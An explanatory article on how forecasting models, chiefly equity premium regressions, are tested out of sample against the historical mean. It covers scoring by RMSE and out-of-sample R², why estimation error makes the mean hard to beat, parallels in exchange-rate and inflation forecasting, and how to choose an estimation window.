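# Out-of-sample evaluation of forecasting models against the historical mean

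## What is an out-of-sample forecast test, and how is it scored?

An out-of-sample forecast test measures how accurate a forecasting method would have been had someone used it at the time. Each forecast uses only data that were available before the outcome, and the researcher then compares the forecasts with what happened. In finance, the most studied case is the return on the stock market. The standard benchmark there is the historical mean, the average of past returns up to the forecast date, used as the forecast of the next return. A model's forecasts must be closer to the outcomes than that average is, and most published models have failed to achieve this reliably.

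The usual target is the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, measured it as the total return on the S&P 500 index, including dividends, minus the Treasury-bill rate, and used older data to extend the series back to the 1870s. From 1872 to 2005 the premium averaged 4.85% a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, more than three times the average. Forecasters of next year's premium are therefore trying to detect a small pattern in very noisy data.

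Most attempts take the form of a predictive regression:

r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + error

Here r(t+1) is next period's equity premium and x(t) is something an investor can observe today, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, an interest rate or the rate of inflation. The number b is the change in the forecast when x rises by one unit, and a is the forecast when x is zero. Researchers normally estimate a and b by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared errors over the available data. If b is set to zero, x drops out of the regression and the least-squares estimate of a is the average of past equity premiums, which is the historical mean forecast.

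### Fitting old data and forecasting new data

A regression on the whole sample produces an in-sample fit, usually summarized by R², the share of the variation in returns that the fitted line accounts for. Least squares chooses a and b using every outcome in the sample, so the line fits chance patterns in that sample along with any lasting pattern. Adding another predictor can never raise the sum of squared errors in the sample, because least squares could always set the new coefficient to zero. It can raise the errors on new data, because a coefficient fitted to a chance pattern adds noise to every later forecast.

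In an extreme case, Welch and Goyal put nearly all of their predictors into one regression, which they call the kitchen sink, and ran it on annual data from 1927 to 2005. Its in-sample R², adjusted for the number of predictors, was 13.81%. The out-of-sample version of this measure, which is zero when a model ties with the historical mean, was −139.03%. The regression's typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical mean.

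### Running the test

Suppose the data contain T periods. The researcher uses the first R as a starting sample, which leaves P = T − R periods to forecast.

1. Compute the average return over the first R periods, and estimate a and b on the same periods.
2. Forecast the return in period R + 1 twice, once with the average and once with the regression, using the latest value of x.
3. Look up the actual return and record how far each forecast missed.
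4. Add that return to the estimation data, compute the average and the coefficients afresh, and forecast the next period.
5. Repeat until the data run out, which yields P forecasts from each method.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, call this a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, a term they take from the economists James Stock and Mark Watson. It is "pseudo" because the researcher already has the whole sample and only pretends not to have seen the later part.

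The estimation window is the past data used to estimate the model for each forecast. An expanding window keeps all past data, so it grows by one observation each period. A rolling window keeps a fixed number of the most recent observations, dropping the oldest when a new one arrives. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, on the first R observations, and never revises them.

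Researchers have no firm rule for where to split the sample. A larger P gives more forecasts and so more evidence about accuracy, while a larger R gives better coefficient estimates for the earliest forecasts. Clark and McCracken found published ratios of P to R from 0.05 to 10, with equal halves fairly common. Welch and Goyal began forecasting 20 years after the start of each data series, then repeated the test with forecasts from 1965 onwards. For the dividend-price ratio, which has 134 annual observations, starting after 20 years means that the first forecast uses 20 years of data and the last uses 133.

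The routine has changed little since then. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 newer and 17 older predictors with data through 2021. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) tests a new predictor against the historical average in the same way, using an expanding window from December 2005 to December 2022.

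The rule about using only available data is easy to break. Governments publish an inflation figure the month after the one it describes, so Welch and Goyal held it back by a month in their monthly regressions. A more serious error is possible when the predictor is itself an estimate. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson had proposed a variable that combines consumption, wealth and income, using coefficients they estimated on their full sample, which included years after the forecast date. With this version of the variable, Welch and Goyal obtained an out-of-sample R² of 16.78% on annual data. When they rebuilt it at each date from the data then available, the R² fell to −4.33%, which showed that the apparent success came from using future data.

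Revised statistics raise a milder version of the same problem. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, also used the consumption, wealth and income series, and they concede that investors may not have had the revised figures in real time. Their earlier drafts reported better results for the series, and they attribute the decline to a 2003 revision of the official data and to the extra years in the test. Prices and interest rates are safer because investors could see them on the day.

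### From errors to a score

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Squaring the errors stops positive and negative ones from cancelling, and averaging the squares gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Its square root, the RMSE, is back in the units of the return, so a reader can take it as the size of a typical miss. Two further measures compare the model with the historical mean:

RMSE difference = RMSE of the historical mean − RMSE of the model

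out-of-sample R² = 1 − (MSE of the model ÷ MSE of the historical mean)

The RMSE difference and the out-of-sample R² are both positive when the model is more accurate than the historical mean, zero when the two are equally accurate, and negative when the model is less accurate. The RMSE difference is in percentage points of return, while the out-of-sample R² is the proportion by which the model's squared error is lower than the historical mean's. The out-of-sample R² has no lower bound because forecast errors can be arbitrarily large, unlike the unadjusted in-sample R² from a regression with an intercept, which cannot be negative.

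For example, if past returns, in percent, are 10, −6, 14 and 2, the historical mean forecast for the next return is 20/4 = 5. The next three returns are 9, −5 and 12. The mean rises to 29/5 = 5.8 after the return of 9 and falls to 24/6 = 4 after the −5. A model forecasts 7, 4 and 3 for the same three returns.

| Period | Outcome | Historical mean | Model | Squared error, mean | Squared error, model | Running total of the difference |
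|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | −5 | 5.8 | 4 | 116.64 | 81 | 47.64 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 81 | 30.64 |

The squared errors add up to 196.64 for the historical mean and 166 for the model. Dividing by three and taking square roots gives RMSEs of 8.10 and 7.44. The RMSE difference is 0.66 percentage points, and the out-of-sample R² is 1 − 166/196.64, or 15.6%.

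The 15.6% comes largely from the second period, when the market fell by 5%. The model did poorly, forecasting a gain of 4%, but the historical mean was off by 1.8 points more. Because both errors were large, that gap made the model's squared error 35.64 lower than the historical mean's. In the first period, a gap of 2 points made it only 12 lower. Squared error gives most of its weight to periods when all the forecasts are badly wrong, which for stocks means crashes and sharp recoveries.

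### How small the real numbers are

No one should expect 15.6% from actual monthly returns. The two measures are linked by

RMSE of the model = RMSE of the historical mean × √(1 − out-of-sample R²)

and for small values this means that the RMSE falls, in proportion, by about half the R². Take a market whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, so that the historical mean has an RMSE of about 5%. A model with an out-of-sample R² of 0.5% lowers that to 4.9875%. The improvement is one eightieth of a percentage point, on a typical miss of five points.

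An out-of-sample R² of 0.5% would be a good result here, although in some fields a good model explains half of the variation. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, tests predictors on data to 2020. The first 32 rows of one table cover predictors that are all monthly except one. Six of the 32 have a positive out-of-sample R², and the highest is 0.74%. Campbell and Thompson argue that gains of this size can still matter to an investor.

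An out-of-sample R² of zero is also slightly harder to reach than it seems. Campbell and Thompson note that when returns are unpredictable, the expected R² is negative because the regression has an extra coefficient to estimate.

### Different numbers under one name

Papers that report an "out-of-sample R²" do not always use the same benchmark. When the model uses a rolling window, the benchmark may be a rolling mean too. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) averages only the returns inside the training window. In the example, a mean of the latest four returns would have forecast 5, 4.75 and 5, with an RMSE of 7.30. The same three model forecasts are less accurate than this benchmark, so the out-of-sample R² is −3.7%.

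Other work divides by the variation around the average of the test period, which nobody could have known on the forecast date. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which forecasts investment for a panel of separate actors, does this in its main results. Its preferred model beats a simpler one by 0.047 on that definition and by 0.067 when the average comes from the training data. The choice of average doesn't affect which of two models scores higher, because both share the denominator, but it can change whether a model scores above zero. In the example, the three returns average 5.33, and the model scores −0.8% against that average.

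Campbell and Thompson give the historical mean another advantage by computing it from returns back to 1871, even when the predictor's data begin decades later. They argue that a real investor would have had access to those returns.

Welch and Goyal's tables add a further wrinkle, since they print an adjusted figure that marks the score down for each coefficient the model estimates. With P forecasts and k coefficients,

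adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (P − 1)/(P − k)

forecastdom's *Replicating Welch & Goyal (2008)* uses this version. The page's R code reruns the test for the dividend-price ratio and matches the published long-sample figure to two decimals. The formula printed in the 2008 article does not match the article's tables. For the dividend-price ratio, it would give roughly −101%, but the table has −2.06%.

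The adjustment matters most in short tests. In the rerun, the dividend-price ratio has an adjusted score of −2.06% when forecasts begin in 1892 and −3.73% when they begin in 1965. The unadjusted scores are almost the same, at −1.16% and −1.14%, so nearly all of the difference between the adjusted scores comes from having 41 forecasts instead of 114. The adjustment can also change a score's sign. Welch and Goyal describe a monthly regression on consumption, wealth and income that beat the historical mean with a plain R² of 0.40% but has an adjusted score of −0.34% in their table.

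### The running plot

A single score for a whole century hides when the model did well. Goyal and Welch (2003), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Dividend Ratios*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to plot the score as it builds up. At each date the line stands at

sum, up to that date, of (squared error of the historical mean − squared error of the model)

In the example, the line takes the values 12, 47.64 and 30.64. It rises in periods when the model was more accurate than the historical mean and falls when it was less accurate. The line is above zero when the model's total squared error since the start of the test is lower than the historical mean's. Its units, squared percentages, are hard to interpret, but the last point always has the same sign as the RMSE difference.

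The plot also shows whether the verdict would change with another start date. Starting later removes the early terms from the sum. Those terms add up to the height of the line at the new start, so every later point drops by that amount. Instead of redrawing the line, the reader can draw a new zero line at that height. If the example had begun with the second forecast, the new zero would lie at 12 and the model would finish 18.64 ahead. If it had begun with the third, the zero would lie at 47.64 and the model would finish 17 behind. Welch and Goyal's charts include a second zero line for a start in 1965. For an earlier end date, the reader just stops at that point on the line.

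Moving the zero line changes which forecasts are scored but not the forecasts themselves, which still use all the data from the beginning of the sample. To see how the model would perform without the data from before 1927, one has to re-estimate it and draw a new curve.

In the forecastdom rerun, the plotted line for the dividend-price ratio changes little for the first half-century, climbs from the Second World War to the early 1970s and peaks around the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. It then drops steeply and falls below zero in the late 1990s. A researcher who stopped in 1975 would have reported success. Goyal and Welch had already found in 2003 that any apparent ability of dividend ratios to forecast the premium came from two years, 1973 and 1974. In their later article, they ask for a line that drifts upwards over most of the sample, does not owe its rise to one short or unusual episode,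 and is still rising in recent decades.

The plot is also used for series other than stock returns. Kellard and Papadimitriou (2026), in *A graphical procedure for equity premium and stock return prediction*, list uses for oil prices, exchange rates, inflation and cryptocurrencies, among others. They also simulated the plot with a worthless predictor. On average, the line was above zero between 20% and 40% of the time, less than the half one might expect, and the share depended mainly on how the researcher splits the sample. With 400 observations and no correlation between shocks to returns and shocks to the predictor, it was 33.4% when P was 0.4 times R and 22.2% when P was twice R.

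Averages can mislead here because a single line often stays on one side of zero for a long time. A line that is above zero for most of the test is therefore weaker evidence that a predictor works than it looks. In a large simulated sample split into equal halves, one in twenty worthless predictors had a line above zero for more than 90.7% of the test.

### Why squared errors

The best single-number forecast depends on how errors are scored. Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution for next year's return and must name a single number f. The expected squared error equals the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between f and the mean. The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best f is the mean. Under absolute error, which counts a miss of 10 as twice as bad as a miss of 5, rather than four times as bad as under squared error, the best f is the median. Raising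 f slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, and these effects balance when half of the probability lies on each side.

The choice between squared and absolute error hardly matters for a symmetric distribution, whose mean and median coincide, but it can reverse a ranking of forecasters when the distribution is skewed. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that is usually small and occasionally very large. A "statistician" who knew the process always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day, regardless of the data. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97).

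Gneiting concludes that either the forecaster should know the score in advance or the evaluator should choose a score that suits the kind of forecast being made. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of political violence and argues that it is incoherent to collect means and then score them by absolute error, since a forecaster who had known the score would have reported a median. In *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, Hodson (2022) argues that neither measure is better in general and that the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. RMSE is best when they follow the normal distribution, and MAE is best when they follow the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution.

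Tests of the equity premium satisfy Gneiting's condition because the benchmark is an average, least squares also aims at a mean, and a mean minimises squared error. Squared error is also the usual score in the field. Of the 14 forecasting papers in the two econometrics journals that Gneiting surveyed for 2008, 13 used it. In the three-forecast example, the model also has the lower mean absolute error, at 6.67 against 7.60 for the historical mean. Welch and Goyal also computed the difference in mean absolute error in earlier drafts of their article, with similar results.

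## Why is the historical mean the benchmark, and why is it hard to beat?

The historical mean is the natural forecast if expected returns never change. Suppose each return is a constant, μ, plus a shock that nobody can foresee:

r(t+1) = μ + e(t+1)

A forecaster who knew the mean return μ would forecast it every period, because the mean of a distribution minimizes expected squared error. Because μ is unknown, the forecaster estimates it with the average of past returns. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which uses ChatGPT to build stock-market predictors, likens this benchmark to a random walk with drift for share prices. In a random walk, past changes don't help forecast the next one, and the drift is the average change per period.

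Because the historical mean is the predictive regression with b set to zero, economists call the two models nested. The regression adds only the predictor x, so comparing the two models' forecasts on the same data tests whether x improves accuracy.

Using the historical mean as a benchmark does not require believing that expected returns are exactly constant. Campbell and Thompson cite the econometric principle that even a false restriction can improve a forecast if it reduces variance by more than it increases bias. Setting b to zero is a restriction of this kind. If the true b is small, the historical mean is slightly wrong most of the time, but a regression estimates b from noisy returns and can easily be wrong by more.

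### How much history to average

Welch and Goyal report an annual standard deviation of 17.79% for the equity premium, so an average over T years has a standard error of 17.79/√T percentage points. That is 4.0 points after 20 years, nearly as large as the 4.85% premium, and 1.5 points after 134 years. The smaller error is the statistical reason to start the average in 1871, as Campbell and Thompson do.

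A rolling mean drops older returns, which may reflect economic conditions that no longer hold, but it is less precise. With a ten-year window, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so the forecast depends heavily on whether returns over the last decade happened to be high or low. The true premium would have to shift by more than five points before the ten-year average became more accurate than the long-run average.

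### The mean or zero?

Some researchers use a forecast of zero instead. This requires no estimation, but it ignores the average return μ, so its MSE is σ² + μ², where σ² is the variance of returns. The historical mean, estimated from T past returns, has an MSE of σ²(1 + 1/T). It is therefore more accurate than zero when T is larger than σ²/μ², which is one over the squared Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by its standard deviation). Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108. At that value, the mean is more accurate after 86 months, and the market index has far more data than this.

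The historical mean is a weaker benchmark for single stocks. If a stock has an average excess return of 0.8% a month and a standard deviation of 15%, its historical mean needs about 350 months of data, or 29 years, to become a more accurate forecast than zero. Many companies have not been listed that long. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu used zero for this reason when they tested machine-learning forecasts of individual stocks in 2020. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their argument that the estimated mean is so noisy that it often does worse than zero. Zero is therefore the stricter test for single stocks, because a model can beat the historical mean merely because that mean is a poor forecast.

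Later work has mostly followed them. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) uses zero as the benchmark for individual stocks and gives the same reason. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) describes the convention as zero for individual stocks and the historical mean for the market index, and says that scores against the two benchmarks should be similar when the mean is close to zero.

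Capponi and colleagues extend the zero benchmark to 17 industry portfolios, where the case for it is weaker. An industry portfolio is much less volatile than a single company's stock, so its average return is easier to estimate. Their alternative score uses the average return over the evaluation period, not a historical mean.

For the market as a whole, a forecast of zero is too easy a benchmark. At Campbell and Thompson's Sharpe ratio, a forecaster who knew the long-run average and repeated it every month would have an R² of about 1.2% against zero. That is higher than the R² that Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's best monthly predictor achieved against the historical mean. For the index, a positive R² against zero may therefore show only that stocks have returned more than Treasury bills.

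### The price of estimating a coefficient

The mean is hard to beat mainly because of estimation error. West and Clark (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, explain that a useless predictor forecasts worse than the mean because estimating its coefficient, whose true value is zero, adds noise. They correct a significance test for this noise. The same reasoning, extended to a predictor that does work, gives a rule for how much data a regression needs to beat the mean.

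Write the return as

r(t+1) = μ + b·(x(t) − m) + e(t+1)

where m is the average of x. Let s² be the variance of the error e and v the variance of x, and let both methods use the same T observations.

The historical mean cannot foresee e, which costs s². It ignores the movements in x, which costs b²v. And it has to estimate the average return, which adds the variance of returns divided by T. Altogether:

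MSE of the historical mean ≈ (s² + b²v)(1 + 1/T)

The regression cannot foresee e either, and its error in the average adds s²/T. Then comes the slope. The least-squares estimate of b has a variance of about s²/(T·v). An error in b does harm in proportion to the distance between x and its average, and the square of that distance is v on average. The two v's cancel, so the slope costs another s²/T:

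MSE of the regression ≈ s²(1 + 2/T)

The charge for the slope is the same whether b is large or zero. Rescaling x doesn't help.

The regression has the lower MSE if b²v/s² is greater than 1/(T + 1). It is easier to read this in terms of the true R², the share of the variance of returns that x would account for if the forecaster knew the coefficients exactly. The ratio b²v/s² equals R²/(1 − R²), so the regression wins if

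R²/(1 − R²) > 1/(T + 1), or roughly 1/T

For a true monthly R² of 0.5%, the left side is 1/199, so the regression needs about 200 months of data, or nearly 17 years, to forecast as accurately as the average. If the true R² is 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 months, or 83 years.

Past that point the regression wins on average, but estimation error still takes part of the gain. This table gives the expected out-of-sample R², computed from the two expected MSEs:

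| Months of data | Useless predictor | True R² of 0.5% | True R² of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.83% | −0.32% | 0.18% |
| 240 | −0.41% | 0.09% | 0.59% |
| 600 | −0.17% | 0.33% | 0.84% |
| 1,200 | −0.08% | 0.42% | 0.92% |

A researcher with 20 years of data and a predictor whose true R² is 0.5% should expect an out-of-sample R² below 0.1%.

The regression needs an even higher true R² to beat the historical mean if the mean is estimated from a longer sample. Suppose the regression uses 240 months and the mean uses 1,200. Estimation error then adds almost nothing to the mean's forecast error, and the true R² that the regression needs rises from 0.41% to 0.74%. A comparison like Campbell and Thompson's therefore doesn't isolate the predictive value of x, since the regression can lose because its average return is estimated from a shorter sample.

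Each additional predictor adds about s²/T to the expected squared forecast error because its coefficient must be estimated, so k useless predictors have an expected out-of-sample R² of about −k/(T + 1). With 15 predictors and 240 months, that is −6.2%. To match the historical mean, the 15 together would need a true monthly R² of almost 6%. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that empirical R²s for returns rarely exceed 5%.

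The approximation makes the regression look better than it is when k is large relative to T. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, the exact result is −k/(T − k − 2), which is −6.7% for 15 predictors and 240 months, and −200% for 12 predictors and 20 years of annual data. Estimation error alone can therefore produce a score as low as the −139% of Welch and Goyal's kitchen-sink regression, which had at most 79 annual observations. Large models can compete with the historical mean only if their coefficients are shrunk towards zero.

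These formulas assume that μ, b and the variance of the errors are constant, that the errors are unrelated to one another and to x, and that x moves about as much within the estimation window as it does afterwards. Slow-moving predictors often violate the last condition. A ratio such as dividends to prices may move much less in 20 years than in a century. Because least squares estimates b from the movements of x, the regression then needs more data than the formula implies. Campbell and Thompson add that for valuation ratios the estimate of b is biased as well as noisy, because these ratios move slowly and their shocks are correlated with returns.

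### Relationships that change

So far b has been constant, so a forecaster could always beat the historical mean by waiting for more data. That is no longer true if b changes. Suppose the coefficient was b₁ during the estimation window and is b₀ now, and the window was so long that the forecaster knows b₁ exactly. The historical mean ignores x, which adds b₀²v to its expected squared error. The regression uses an outdated coefficient, which adds (b₀ − b₁)²v. If both coefficients are positive, the regression is more accurate only if b₀ is more than half of b₁, however much old data went into estimating b₁.

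There are plenty of reasons to expect the relationship between predictors and returns to change. Campbell and Thompson write that the behaviour of interest rates changed dramatically in 1951, when the Federal Reserve reached an accord with the Treasury, and that their interest-rate predictors would look better in a sample that began later. They link the weak recent record of the dividend-price ratio to companies buying back their own shares, which returns money to shareholders without raising dividends. Capponi and colleagues add shifts in policy and the business cycle. Laguerre proves, for a class of large models, that beating a forecast of zero requires a stronger signal when the relationship drifts.

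Noise makes a long sample necessary, but a longer sample also gives the relationship more time to change. If the true R² is 0.5%, forecasters need at least 17 years of data, and the relationship has to keep most of its strength over that time and into the forecast period.

### Searching and competition

Researchers try many variables and tend to report the ones that worked, which Campbell and Thompson list among the standing worries about this literature. If 20 useless and unrelated variables each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 240 months of data, a variable that just reaches the usual threshold (a coefficient twice its standard error) has an in-sample R² of about 1.7%. If it is useless, its expected out-of-sample R² is −0.4%. The search raises expectations for the variable without changing how it performs on new data. It can also contaminate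 the out-of-sample test, because a researcher who has the whole sample can discard the variables that failed in the later part.

A predictor that works can also weaken as investors trade on it. If a variable reliably signals high returns next month, traders who know this will buy now, which raises prices immediately and leaves less return to forecast. Capponi and colleagues cite work by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff showing that the returns to predictors decline after the predictors become widely known. By the halfway rule, a regression whose coefficient was estimated before the decline can then forecast worse than the mean.

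Campbell and Thompson use the same logic to argue that readers should be suspicious of regressions with a large R², which they call "too profitable to believe". In their model, an investor who bases the size of the investment on the forecast, with no limit on borrowing, would roughly double the average excess return with a monthly R² of 1.2%. With an R² of 5%, the return would be more than five times what it would be without the forecast, partly because the investor would take more risk.

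The true R² can still be above zero. Competition removes easy profits, but it need not remove a higher expected return that compensates for greater risk. If investors demand a higher return for holding stocks in a recession, expected returns vary over time and nobody has an incentive to trade the variation away. But competition suggests that any remaining predictability is small, which is when estimation error harms forecasts most.

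### Exchange rates

Economists have run into the same difficulty elsewhere, most famously with exchange rates. The naive forecast there is a random walk without drift, which predicts that next month's rate will equal today's.

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared a random walk with the leading economic models of exchange rates at the time. These models explained the exchange rate by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one version added trade balances. The data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies started to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff made their first forecasts in November 1976, one to twelve months ahead, and re-estimated every model each month as new data arrived. They gave the economic models an advantage by using the actual future values of money, income and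 the other explanatory variables, so the models only had to translate these values into an exchange rate.

None of the main models had a lower RMSE than the random walk. In one further attempt, Meese and Rogoff replaced the money variables with price levels. The table shows the RMSE, in percent, of the random walk and of whichever of the three modified models did best in each case:

| Exchange rate | Random walk, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
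|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

Choosing the best model after seeing the results favours the models, yet they at best matched the random walk. A few other variants beat it for a particular currency and horizon, but not consistently. The random walk was not a good forecast in absolute terms either, since its error on the yen was 18%.

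Meese and Rogoff also tried a random walk with an estimated drift, the equivalent of the historical mean. It did slightly better than the random walk without drift for the pound at six and twelve months, and much worse for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. This is unsurprising given the rule for choosing between the mean and zero. With the 44 monthly changes available for the first forecast, and errors as large as the pound's, estimating the drift would improve forecasts only if the true drift exceeded about 4.6% a year.

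Meese and Rogoff thought estimation error might fully explain why the purely statistical models failed to beat the random walk, since imposing a roughly correct restriction tends to improve forecasts. They doubted that it fully explained the economic models' failure. In a companion study, they took the economic models' coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them freely, and the models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months. The remaining explanations are that the economic relationships shifted during the 1970s or that the models were wrong to begin with.

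Forty years of further attempts have weakened the result but not overturned it. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and divided each by the error of the random walk. The average ratio was 1.042, so a typical model's RMSE was about 4% larger than the random walk's. They found no sign that the ratio was lower for more recent forecast periods. Models in which exchange rates return to purchasing power parity, the level at which goods cost the same in both countries, had ratios about 7% lower than monetary models, other things equal. Nonlinear and structural methods had ratios 5% to 6% higher than simple linear ones. Pooling several currencies in one estimation lowered the ratio by about 3%, and the ratio was also lower at longer horizons.

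Most of this pattern fits the estimation-error account, in which extra coefficients add to forecast error and extra observations per coefficient reduce it. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, had already recommended pooled estimation and long horizons. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model of the dollar fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s but has fitted better almost continuously since. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy. However, their evidence concerns in-sample fit, and Meese and Rogoff's models had also fitted well in sample.

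### Inflation

For inflation, the alternative to the naive forecast was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. In its modern form, inflation accelerates when unemployment is below a certain rate, called the NAIRU, and slows when unemployment is above it. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared three kinds of forecast based on this idea with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year would be the same as over the last. None was more accurate than the naive forecast. The models were no more likely than a coin flip to predict a change in the inflation rate correctly.

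*The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) reports that from 1984 to 1999, the naive forecast was 88% more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve and at least 4% more accurate than a version that used an index of 85 economic indicators. It was about as accurate as a version that used past unemployment and inflation. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, available to the researchers only up to 1996, had errors 1% larger than those of the naive forecast.

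The relationship had changed, as Clement also describes. An unemployment rate of 4% pointed to a one-point rise in inflation on data from 1960 to 1983, but only a quarter-point rise on data from 1984 to 1999. The slope had fallen to roughly a quarter of its old value, well below half, so a forecaster who relied on the old slope would have done better to ignore unemployment.

In a passage that the columnist Stephen Mihm quotes, Atkeson and Ohanian explain that a model based on an economic relationship is not a useful guide for policy if it can't forecast inflation better than last year's rate does. They did not claim that last year's rate was the best possible forecast. The historical mean is the same kind of minimum standard in tests of stock returns, so beating it is a modest achievement.

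Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, later tested 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation, with data from 1953 to early 2008. They conclude that Atkeson and Ohanian's specific result is quite sensitive to the period and the forecast horizon. Stock and Watson's results still support the broader claim that, since 1985, Phillips curves have not on average beaten good forecasts based on past inflation alone. But Phillips curves beat a simple model of past inflation almost throughout 1965 to 1990, and they did well again in the late 1990s after doing poorly in the middle of the decade. Stock and Watson suspect that, despite the average results, most forecasters would still lower their inflation forecast if they learned that unemployment was about to jump by two percentage points, and they think this may be justified.

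*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) observes that central banks still often find naive forecasts hard to outperform consistently, because these forecasts are robust and less prone to overfitting. In a large comparison in *Forecasting Inflation*, Faust and Wright (2013) found that surveys of forecasters, which reflect human judgment, beat model-based forecasts, often by a wide margin. A smooth path from the survey's estimate of current inflation to its long-run forecast did about as well as the full survey. That path requires good estimates of current and long-run inflation, but almost no fitted coefficients.

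## How does the estimation window change the result?

A longer estimation window reduces noise in the estimates but increases the risk that the average return, or its relation to a predictor, changed during the window. How far back the data should go depends on which effect matters more.

Clark and McCracken define three estimation windows by the observations used for a forecast made at the end of period t. An expanding window uses observations 1 to t, a rolling window uses t − R + 1 to t, and a fixed window uses 1 to R, where R is the length of the starting sample. With R equal to 240 months, the forecast for month 601 uses months 1 to 600 under the expanding window, 361 to 600 under the rolling window and 1 to 240 under the fixed window. If the relationship being estimated never changed, the expanding window would be best because it has the most data. A fixed window is less precise than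 an expanding one and, unlike a rolling window, doesn't protect against change.

### A shift in the mean

Suppose a forecaster has 80 years of returns with an annual standard deviation of 16%. The average return shifted by δ percentage points 20 years ago and has stayed at its new level, which the forecaster wants to estimate.

The average of all 80 years has a variance of 16²/80 = 3.2. It is also biased, because 60 of the 80 years come from before the shift, so on average it misses the new level by three quarters of δ. The average of the last 20 years has no bias, but its variance is 16²/20 = 12.8. The expected squared errors are therefore

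all 80 years: (0.75δ)² + 3.2

last 20 years: 12.8

For a shift of 2 points, using the full record gives an expected squared error of 2.25 + 3.2, or about 5.5. A forecaster who knew exactly when the mean had changed and used only the data since then would have more than twice that error. Using only the recent data gives a smaller expected error only if the shift exceeds about 4.1 points, which is most of the 4.85% that the equity premium has averaged since 1872.

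The break-even shift of 4.1 points is also the standard error of the difference between the averages before and after the shift. In general, dropping the old data reduces the expected forecast error only when the true shift is larger than the standard error of its estimate. The usual test, which requires a difference of about two standard errors, would detect a shift of exactly that size only about one time in six. If the shift had happened five years ago instead of 20, the break-even size would be 7.4 points.

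The choice of estimation window makes little difference to the accuracy of a single forecast, since next year's return has an unpredictable variance of 256. With a shift of 2 points, the RMSE is 16.17% using all the data and 16.40% using the last 20 years. But that gap of 0.23 points is large for this field, where a good predictor may improve the RMSE by less.

### How much old data to keep

The choice is not only between keeping all the old data and keeping none. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, work out how many observations from before a break a forecaster should include. For a simple average, with the same volatility before and after the break, their formula reduces to

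best share of old data = σ² ÷ (2 × n × δ²)

where σ² is the variance of returns and n is the number of observations since the break. If the formula gives a share larger than the record can supply, the forecaster should use everything. Applied to the example, it gives these expected squared errors:

| Shift, in points | All 80 years | Last 20 years | Best window | Error with best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
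| 0 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 80 years | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 12.8 | 80 years | 5.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 33 years | 10.2 |
| 6 | 23.5 | 12.8 | 24 years | 11.7 |

Even after a shift of 6 points, a few years of old data help. They add little bias because they are a small part of the average, and they reduce its variance, which is still large.

Pesaran and Timmermann show that data from before a break help a forecast more when the break is small, when few observations have accumulated since, and when volatility rose at the break, because the older observations are then less noisy. If volatility fell sharply, using only the data since the break may work best.

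The same trade-off applies to the slope of a predictive regression, for which they derive a separate formula. If a predictor had a true monthly R² of 0.5% for 50 years and has had no power in the ten years since, estimating the slope on all 60 years adds about 0.49% of the variance of returns to the expected squared error. Estimating it on the last ten years alone adds about 0.85%. The longer window does better even though five sixths of its data come from a relationship that no longer exists. The historical mean, which leaves the predictor out, beats both, because a better window can only reduce the error from a predictor that no longer works.

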